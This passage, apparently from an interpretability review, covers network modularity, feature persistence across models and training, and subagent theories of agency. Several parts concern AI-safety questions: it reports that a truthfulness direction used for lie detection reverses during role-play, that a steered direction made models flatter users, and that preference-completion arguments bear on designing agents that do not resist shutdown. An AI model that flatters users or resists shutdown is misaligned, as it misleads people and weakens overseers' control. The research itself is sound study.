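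With two equal groups, *Q* can't exceed 0.5. At 0.35, about the same as for the two triangles, the groups could have little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, which leaves fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the groups in each direction. The third measure rose earlier, but not by much until *Q* reached about 0.4. Someone who mapped the connections and found two clear clusters could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the clusters did different jobs.

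### Early searches for modules

Much of the early work on trained networks looked at structure. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divided networks into 12 clusters and measured how much of each cluster's connection strength led outside it. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the measurement, since even random weights form some clusters. All the large image-recognition models they tested were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller networks depended on how they had been trained.

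Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of images that the networks could process separately before combining the results. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks trained on pairs from the same class. This fits the idea that clusters come from separate computations, but it doesn't show what any particular cluster computes.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one task. They then reversed the mask to see what the network could do without those weights. One recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, had learned to do two additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left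 accuracy on the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the first at 99%.

This is a very clean double dissociation, but both modules perform addition, which an engineer would have implemented once and reused. Csordás and colleagues found that networks tend to use different weights for different functions but don't reuse weights for identical ones. In these experiments, weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute. A double dissociation can therefore show that two sets of weights are separate without showing that they perform different functions.

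Béna and Goodman point out that a learned mask can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights. Much of that performance then comes from the search for the module. They checked that their own masks performed substantially better on trained networks. Newer methods also raise the question of how much the search contributes.

### Modules that no single neuron belongs to

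Most of these methods assign individual neurons or weights to modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network can have functional modules even if every neuron takes part in several functions. The modules may be directions, or groups of directions, that run across many neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose one function depends on a quantity *a* and another depends on *b*:

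| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | What separates *a* from *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | Nothing is needed, because each neuron already holds one quantity |
| *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* | A rotation of 45 degrees |
| *a* + *b* | *b* | Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, which is not a rotation |

In the second row, removing either neuron would damage both functions, but after a rotation an experimenter can remove *a* and leave *b* intact. In the third row, *a* and *b* lie along directions 45 degrees apart. No rotation can put them on separate axes, because rotations preserve angles.

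Saha and colleagues used a map to divide activations into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. They trained the map so that each function's block contains enough information to perform that function. They tested three kinds of map, each more general than the one before. A permutation only reorders the neurons, an orthogonal map can also rotate the activations, and an invertible linear map can also stretch and skew them.

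In recurrent networks, they then ablated the blocks. At every time step they applied the map, set one block to zero, reversed the map and let the network continue. They scored the result with a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(*c*_A, *c*_B))

Δ_A and Δ_B are the intended drops in accuracy, and *c*_A and *c*_B are the accidental drops on the other task. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger accidental one, or zero if the result is negative.

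Ten of the networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a cue that told them which to report. Ablation gave these average results:

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the accidental ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. It could hardly exceed 0.37 here, because a network that guesses is right half the time. Only the general linear maps produced the dissociation, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero. The residual block also mattered to both tasks, so the network doesn't consist of just two independent parts.

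The double-addition network in the 2020 experiments would score about 0.97 on this index, although its two modules do the same thing. The index measures how separate two functions are, and the experimenter chooses the functions.

### The effect of the activation function

Saha and colleagues also trained networks with 256 units on 11 tasks, using two nonlinearities, softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) and tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1). They compared the Anti task, which requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with DM1, which requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

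| How the units were divided | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, ranked by how much they varied on each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly on one of the two tasks, so dividing the units themselves worked fairly well. In the tanh networks, only 30% did. A learned reordering of the tanh units raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation.

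Tanh acts on each unit separately, so the neurons in these networks have a privileged basis, but the parts that could be damaged separately didn't correspond to the neurons. A privileged basis may make neurons a natural place to start, but they aren't necessarily the right units for every function.

The softplus score fell from 0.73 with a rotation to 0.70 with a general linear map. Every rotation is also a general linear map, so the search evidently missed the best one. The search kept whichever map scored highest on a simpler measure related to the index, which could also favour maps that looked modular by chance. The researchers calculated the final scores on held-out trials, which limits this problem.

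### Pretrained vision and language models

According to the paper's abstract, functions in vision and language models also dissociate under ablation. For these models, however, both the main text and the appendix report a retrieval test instead. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate an image's content from its artistic style, and a sentence's meaning from its grammar. They then checked which images or sentences were closest together in each block.

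When both blocks used a general linear map, the style block in Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, found 16.1 times as many images in the right style as the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. For content, the ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most other types of vision model followed the same pattern, but ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers, showed little separation even with a general map.

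A score of 0 would mean that both blocks found the right sentence equally often, and 1 that only the intended block found it. For Pythia 410M, a small language model, the scores for grammar were 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general map. The scores for meaning were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, respectively.

These results show that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately. For example, in the motion-and-colour networks, researchers found a single direction in the activations that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest removing a vision model's content block to test whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

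### Do flexible maps find modules or make them?

The more freedom a map has, the less we learn about the network from a successful separation. In the two-neuron example, a general linear map can separate *a* from *b* whenever the two neurons hold different mixtures of them, but a rotation can do so only if *a* and *b* lie at right angles. If the map is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm (see the previous section). Recurrent networks are a harder case than the example because the network must keep computing after each ablation, but the concern still applies.

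Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion-and-colour networks, their learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. These controls rule out the possibility that any sufficiently flexible map would score as high. They are not very demanding, though, because a random map in 256 dimensions would probably miss a real module too.

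Pairs of tasks that share a computation are a better test, because a method that finds modules where none exist should find them in these pairs too. DM1 has a variant with a delay between the two stimuli, and another in which the network must also ignore some of the input. When the researchers tried to separate DM1 from either variant, the index never rose above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. They also failed to separate an image's content from its category in a vision model. This result is less informative, because an image's content determines its category, so no method could fully separate them.

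None of these controls varies the network. An untrained vision model might also keep texture and shape apart, because they are different properties of the pixels. If a general map separated them equally well in an untrained model, the modules would reflect little of what the trained model had learned. Heap and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders, described earlier, shows why trained and untrained models are worth comparing.

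A map should also work on new material, and the results here are encouraging. The content and style blocks still tracked shape and texture in images designed to make the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The language maps were trained on one collection of sentences and tested on another.

The rotation result in the tanh networks is the hardest to dismiss, because a rotation can't stretch or skew anything. The dissociation between motion and colour depends entirely on general maps, so the controls matter more for it. Some of the general maps for vision models stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, but the dissociation did not depend on these extreme cases.

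### Specialised units in language models

Neuroscientists find specialised brain regions with a localizer, a pair of tasks that differ mainly in the function of interest. One study applied this method to language models and found units whose removal significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) later tried to extend the result to mathematics and to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe.

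To find units for theory of mind, the researchers compared activations on ten stories about false beliefs with activations on ten stories about photographs that no longer matched reality. For mathematics, they compared activations on hard and easy sums. They then removed the localizer's top-ranked 1% of units and compared the effect with that of removing random units or the least active ones. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images.

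The supposedly specialised units were no more important than the controls. On one mathematics benchmark, removing these units did significantly less harm than removing the least active ones. Removing the units found with the mathematics localizer also harmed theory of mind more than removing those found with the theory-of-mind localizer, which is close to the opposite of a double dissociation.

Jamaa and colleagues point out that their localizers used few examples and that they studied only the outputs of whole transformer blocks. Better localizers might find real modules, or some functions may not have separate machinery. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also describes ablating localised subnetworks, in 13 language models, and reports evidence that theory of mind is functionally integrated with pragmatic reasoning, which works out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Saha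 and colleagues' results suggest that modules may instead exist but cut across individual units. Ablating blocks of directions in language models could help decide between these explanations.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their experts. These experts are structural modules by design, but the design does not guarantee that each one specialises in a recognisable ability. If one expert receives most of the French text, that is evidence of selectivity. To show that it is a module for French, a researcher would have to find that removing it harmed French but not other abilities, and that removing another expert harmed a different ability but not French. This test could be hard to interpret because experts that process the same token might compensate for one another, and some models also have an expert that is always active.

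An expert is also a coarse unit of explanation. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, most of the neurons in the chosen experts contribute little to any one token, as discussed in the earlier section on neurons. We can therefore know which experts processed a token without knowing which of their neurons contributed substantially.

### Training networks to be modular

If training doesn't reliably produce modules, developers could train for them directly. Filan and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favoured separable clusters. In a small network that classified shrunken images of digits, this increased clusterability with little loss of accuracy. The term took too much computation to use routinely on large networks, so they also tried a simpler method. Before training, they assigned each neuron to a group at random, strengthened the connections within groups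 and weakened those between them. This also caused little loss of accuracy.

The clusters might still have no distinct functions, as Béna and Goodman's results show. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) found that enforcing clusterability reduced accuracy and didn't give the modules meaningful roles. Its alternative is to make groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, so each input uses only a few groups. This kept accuracy close to an ordinary network's, and the groups' activity became correlated with particular classes of input.

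How much modularity reduces performance therefore seems to depend on how a developer imposes it. Rules about connections restrict how parts can communicate, and Béna and Goodman's task required unusually little communication because each group needed only one bit from the other. With so few connections, performance would probably fall on a task that required the groups to exchange more information. Competition instead restricts which parts work on an input, and it appears to reduce performance less, at least in image classifiers and similar networks. It is not clear that either result would hold for a large language model, where one sentence may require grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning at once. A group's correlation with a class of input also shows only selectivity, so a developer who trained a network this way would still have to remove each group to find out what it does.

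## Whether the parts persist across training, copies and conversations

Identifying a part takes a lot of work, and the result is more useful if it lasts. But a label that is right for one model may be wrong for a newer one, or for the same model after further training or a long conversation.

A claim that a part persists can mean that the part still exists, that the same method still finds it, or that it still plays the same role. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, a mechanic who opens the new version of a familiar car might not find the fuel pump because it has moved, or might find a pump in the old place that now circulates coolant.

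### Neurons in separately trained copies

The simplest way to test whether parts persist across training is to train the same design several times, changing only the random seed. Neuron 40 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 40 in another, so researchers have to match neurons by when they fire. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others.

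With so many pairs, some correlations will be fairly high by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each neuron matched random mixtures of another copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with the best-matching real neuron exceeded its correlation with the best-matching mixture by more than 0.5, averaged over the other copies. For example, a neuron with average correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 would pass. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) passed, and about 4.2% passed in GPT-2 Small.

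These are low figures for copies with the same design and training data. The threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and the test can miss a concept that one copy holds in a single neuron and another spreads over several. Still, the universal neurons stood out because they fired rarely but strongly and usually had clear meanings. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five copies through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. These few neurons matter to the models' performance, since removing them significantly increased loss.

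Copies trained from different random seeds don't behave identically either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that during training the copies' predictions became much more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again, although small models never reached this last stage. The copies agreed more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the". So some differences between the copies' parts may reflect real differences in how the copies behave.

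### One dictionary for several models

A concept might recur across models even if no single neuron does, because two models can represent it along different directions. Only a minority of latents match between separately trained sparse autoencoders, so some researchers now train one dictionary on several models at once.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared sparse autoencoder (SAE) on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one numbered list of latents. During training, the latent values computed from one model have to reconstruct all four models' activations. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variation as separate SAEs did. Its latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs whose latents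 the researchers matched after training. Descriptions of latents written for one model often fitted the others, though this test covered only the minority of latents with a clear description in at least one model.

The method itself produced some of the agreement, because the training rewarded it. Ognev and colleagues also froze the list of latents and attached new models, including one from an unrelated developer. Each new model got its own encoder and decoder, and came to use the latents much as the original four did. This suggests that a simple encoder can pick out many of the same concepts in a new model. But the encoder's training was guided by which latents the original models used, and an SAE trained on the new model alone might still divide that model differently.

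*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a design with less direct pressure towards shared features. It maps the activations of several models into a common space, then trains an ordinary SAE there without labelling the activations by model. On the same text, any two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active latents, and about as many when the pair included a model the SAE wasn't trained on.

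### Are models converging?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. To measure this, the researchers took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each captioned picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model's activations and the ten most similar captions according to a language model's. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists, counting a picture and its caption as the same item.

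*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes no consensus on what the models converge to. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical. When they increased the number of pictures to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable. The vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be whatever other car is available. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

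Similarity scores also depend on the models' size and on how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wide models can look similar by chance, and that deep models offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which inputs were paired. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, which leaves global convergence an open question. On one global measure, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score alone is not evidence that models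 have learned the same things.

Even perfect convergence of this kind would not mean that two models have the same parts. Rotating a model's activations leaves every distance between them unchanged, so two models could have the same neighbours for every activation without any matching neurons. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers must specify which differences to ignore before they can assess convergence. Allowing any linear transformation can make a match on a small sample almost trivial, while requiring all distances to be identical generally rules out a match between models of different sizes.

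### How crosscoders compare models

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a model before fine-tuning and another afterwards, and finds different latents. The model may have changed, or the two SAEs may have learned different dictionaries, as they do even when trained on the same fixed model.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both versions. It reads their activations on the same text and produces a single sparse code **f**. Each latent has one direction for rebuilding the activations of version A and another for version B:

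**x̂**ᴬ = **D**ᴬ**f** + **b**ᴬ  **x̂**ᴮ = **D**ᴮ**f** + **b**ᴮ

Researchers then compare the lengths of the two directions for each latent *j*:

share of B = ‖**D**ⱼᴮ‖ / (‖**D**ⱼᴬ‖ + ‖**D**ⱼᴮ‖)

A share near 0.5 suggests that both versions contain the feature, and a share near 1 suggests that only B does. If A and B are checkpoints (saved stages) of one model, the angle between the directions also indicates how far the feature has rotated.

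This procedure treats a feature as the same one if a single code fits both versions, even if its direction has changed completely. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) extends the idea to many checkpoints. Each feature keeps its number, but its direction, its strength and the tokens on which it is active can change. The earlier comparisons of SAEs with different seeds instead required similar directions, so a latent that had turned by 60 degrees no longer matched. Whether a rotated feature has persisted therefore depends partly on which standard the researcher chooses.

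### Features that appear, fade and return

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three language models. They also estimated how much ablating each feature would affect the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The table gives each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect in Pythia 1B:

| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
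|---|---|---|---|
| "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", usually as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Multi-word nouns, often in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, features often responded to particular strings of letters, and later ones responded to grammatical categories. The model's accuracy on the task rose from about 50% to above 90% by 4 billion tokens of training and then stayed steady, but the features behind it kept changing. The feature for "man" almost lost its effect on the task and later regained it. Stable behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the parts are stable. The features' effects are estimates from gradients, and their labels involve some judgement.

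Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They found that most features began to form around the same point in training, and that more complex features emerged later.

Other researchers keep a single SAE fixed while the model changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the set of active features drifted smoothly during reinforcement learning, with the most drift in the last layers. Of the features active before or after training, 72% were active at both times. However, even before training, the SAE left 52% of the variation in activations unexplained, so these results cover only part of the model's activity.

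A fixed dictionary also becomes less accurate as the activations change. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that refitting the dictionary can restore its accuracy but does not guarantee that individual features keep their organisation. A researcher who refits the dictionary therefore has to check its labels again.

### Features that only seemed new

Early crosscoder studies found latents that seemed to exist only in the chat version of a model, which suggested that fine-tuning had created new concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 sparsity penalty can produce such latents even when both the base and chat versions contain the concept.

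One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model, and the latent's activation is 1. With λ = 0.2, as in the earlier SAE example, the penalty shortens each direction by up to 0.1. This leaves the chat direction with length 0.9 and the base direction with length 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

The other cause is that when both models contain a concept equally, a crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with a separate latent for each model. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because it depends on the total length of the directions, weighted by activation.

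To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues tested whether each supposedly chat-only latent was specific to chat by measuring how well it could help reconstruct the *base* model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead, largely avoided the problem, because using two latents for one concept uses up two of the allowed places. Most of its chat-only latents passed, including ones for refusals and for false statements by the user. But the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations.

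Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features unique to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that standard crosscoders favour shared features because these reduce the error for both models at once. To counter this, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model's own features. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts unique to one model, but usually produced more false positives.

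A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a Qwen feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Since reserved features are exclusive by design, the researchers also trained a direct linear map between the two models and checked whether a translated feature steered the other model in the same way. Reserved features failed to transfer more often than the apparently exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, which supports the claim that reserved features are specific to one model.

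### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Even if nobody changes the weights, a direction may not keep its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with both answers and fitted a classifier to the activations at "yes" or "no". They then scored the direction by adding up, over all the questions:

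margin = Σ [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

A positive margin means that the direction generally ranks true answers higher, and a negative one means that the ranking has reversed.

When a user declared it "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. The direction might have tracked the expected answer instead of the true one, so the researchers fitted a new direction that also worked on opposite day. They tested the new direction in a conversation about whether the model was conscious and in a role-play in which the model claimed to be a god. The ranking of answers stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic.

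Replaying another model's script had a similar effect to having the model write the conversation itself. When a script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the ranking switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think this is more consistent with the model playing a role than with a change in its underlying beliefs. In separate experiments, steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

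The experiments covered relatively few conversations and did not establish that the factuality direction causes the model's answers. The result is still a problem for a lie detector that relies on one end of the direction always meaning "true". It is also a problem for SAEs, because researchers who label latents usually assume that a latent means the same thing throughout a text.

A part can be real even if its meaning changes with context. When two switches control a staircase light, flipping either one changes the light, but whether "up" means "on" for one switch depends on the position of the other. "Up means on" is therefore wrong half the time, while a rule that uses both positions is always right. Someone who averaged over the other switch's positions would wrongly conclude that this switch had no effect. The factuality direction may similarly track what counts as true in the model's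 current role. That would explain why scientific facts kept their ranking while the ranking of claims about the role reversed, but the explanation needs testing on new roles.

### Which kind of persistence the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that some parts recur, including a small share of neurons and many features for common words and broad categories. Whether a method finds them again depends on its settings, since crosscoders can make shared features look exclusive or vice versa. There is less evidence that a recurring part keeps its role.

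Some roles carry over between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to translate a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, and it made both models flatter users in similar ways. Ognev and colleagues found more mixed results. They scored how well each shared latent's activations and effects on the output matched its concept. Many descriptions transferred well, but the scores correlated at only about 0.5 across pairs of models. Latents that detected particular tokens never steered any of the models.

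Even similar features in one model can have different roles. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both fire on "green" and promote green-related words. When researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second did not change it. When they asked for green's hex colour code, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The two features had different connections to later features, and their labels did not reflect this difference.

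## Theories that treat one agent as many subagents

Some theorists explain an agent's behaviour by how its subagents compete and cooperate. These subagents would want things, unlike circuits or a feature that fires on "green".

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave the idea its best-known form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In Minsky's account, when a child stacks blocks, a process called Builder relies on simpler processes that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Builder competes with Wrecker, which knocks towers down, and processes for eating or sleeping may override both. Minsky called the parts agents but made the lowest ones too simple to need a mind, hoping to explain intelligence without assuming it. More recent theories keep the competition but usually give the parts beliefs or goals like those of the whole agent. A later section discusses whether such parts explain anything.

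### A committee that must agree

Decision theorists usually describe an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and assume that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. One argument for this is that an agent with circular preferences wastes resources. If it would pay a cent to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to swap C for A, it can end up with A again after spending three cents.

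The argument doesn't cover an agent that has no preference between some options. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom, and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni. An indifferent agent would switch for a tiny discount, but this one may refuse because its preferences are incomplete. Even so, nobody can use those preferences to drain its money.

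A committee behaves in the same way if it accepts a trade only when no member objects. Suppose one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Utility for the first member | Utility for the second member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse. Neither objects to a swap from plain cheese to any other pizza, or from one topping to both.

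Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each option becomes a point with one coordinate per member, and the committee accepts a move only if no coordinate falls. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

The construction also covers preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after visiting Washington, but Boston to New York after visiting Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states. No trade leads from one to the other, so the agent can't have a preference between them. Similarly, two financial markets with the same prices may hold different portfolios if different traders have grown rich, and no trader will give wealth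 away just to move from one distribution of wealth to the other.

Wentworth suggests that human behaviour may approximate the choices of such a committee, but the theorem doesn't identify its members. In another committee, the first member could rank the pizzas from worst to best as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both, and the second as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Unlike the members in the table, each of these values the other's favourite topping, yet the two committees accept and refuse exactly the same swaps. A single agent with no members, programmed with a list of acceptable swaps, would also behave the same way. Wentworth imagines checking whether a brain contains several negotiating optimisers by scanning all its connections and looking for them. Wentworth would bet on several rather than one, but that is a prediction about the mechanism, which the theorem doesn't cover.

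### Agreeing in advance

Four years later, Wentworth decided that the original argument had overlooked contracts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give an example in which they share a pizza and each can veto a change:

| Pizza | John Wentworth's utility | David Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
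| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could gain if each gave up a veto.

Suppose that on 50 evenings David and John have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If either of them can veto a swap, they eat 50 mushroom and 50 anchovy pizzas, which gives David a total utility of 200 and John 150. Without vetoes, they eat 50 anchovy and 50 pepperoni pizzas, and David's total rises to 250 and John's to 200.

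If the first kind of evening happens only 20 times and the second 80 times, a contract to give up both vetoes would lower David's total from 260 to 220. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one in four, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays at 80, and 20 pepperoni pizzas replace the 20 mushroom ones. Both totals then rise by 20 on average.

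If both subagents give up their vetoes, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, as a single agent with a utility function might. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same incentive exists whenever a committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. They conclude that subagents tend to bargain towards a single utility function. Someone who observed the pair only after they agreed might be unable to tell that they had been two subagents.

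The four pizzas in the first table don't meet this condition, and Wentworth and Lorell would say that a utility function can already describe them by giving pepperoni and mushroom equal utility. But adding a discounted mushroom pizza would create the pattern if both members like saving money and the first still won't give up pepperoni for the discounted mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell point out several of the argument's gaps. The members need similar expectations about future offers, or they may not find a contract that suits both. They also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, unless each member's utilities take future trades into account. Most economists deny that a single utility function can summarise a real market. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if it can't, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. But such contracts may cost more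 to arrange than they are worth.

This matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design agents that don't resist being shut down. If such an agent had a reason to complete its preferences, it might lose the property that made it safe. Thornley replies that the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. A committee could instead look ahead and reject only plans that every member likes less than some other available plan. If it has mushroom and expects to be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it will not keep the mushroom. But it can end with either of the others without preferring one to the other. Avoiding waste therefore doesn't by itself require a single utility function.

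### One theory for every scale

A contract is useful only if its members keep it and negotiate truthfully. In 2025, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, used the name coalitional agency for a theory built around this problem. In this theory, an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, and these consist of smaller subagents in turn. The theory is meant to be scale-free, meaning that the same account should apply to a person's drives, the person, a company and a country.

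Ngo wants this because similar conflicts seem to occur at all these levels, and because the main obstacle to one goal is often another goal in the same agent. Expected utility theory explains much about bargaining between agents but treats each agent as a unit. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its inputs. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either correct it or act to make it true, and goals are predictions that it keeps instead of correcting. Ngo likes that this unites beliefs with goals, but thinks it doesn't explain how goals inside one agent might bargain with or deceive each other.

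The usual way to merge several utility maximisers is to add up their utilities with fixed weights. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, all ways of dividing the cake are equally good. Ngo thinks the two would do better to agree on a procedure in which neither can gain by cheating, such as one cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece. For a complex agent, Ngo suggests prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs, auctions to choose between their plans and votes to combine their values.

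Critics defend the simpler theory that an agent maximises a single utility function. If Alice really values cake in proportion to its size, she should prefer a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much cake to a guaranteed share, so she should accept an agreement that gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, an equally weighted sum of utilities already favours an even split. More generally, two merging agents should want a deal that can't be improved for one without hurting the other, and critics argue that a single utility maximiser, sometimes chosen by a coin toss, can deliver any such deal. Ngo accepts much of this for ideal bargainers. But when the agents can hide information, a deal that gives all the cake to one of them rewards Bob for exaggerating how expensive it is to supply Alice, and whoever loses out has a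 reason to break the agreement. Another objection to subagent theories is that an individual agent could choose to take other agents' views into account without being made of subagents.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, has worked on a similar project called hierarchical agency. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviewed Kulveit about it and about active inference. In *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024), a dialogue with Anthropic's Claude, Kulveit sets three requirements for a mathematical theory of agents made of agents. First, the whole and its parts must be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Second, the theory must be able to describe real situations, such as a company that gains power at its employees' expense. Third,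 the objects must have something like goals and beliefs.

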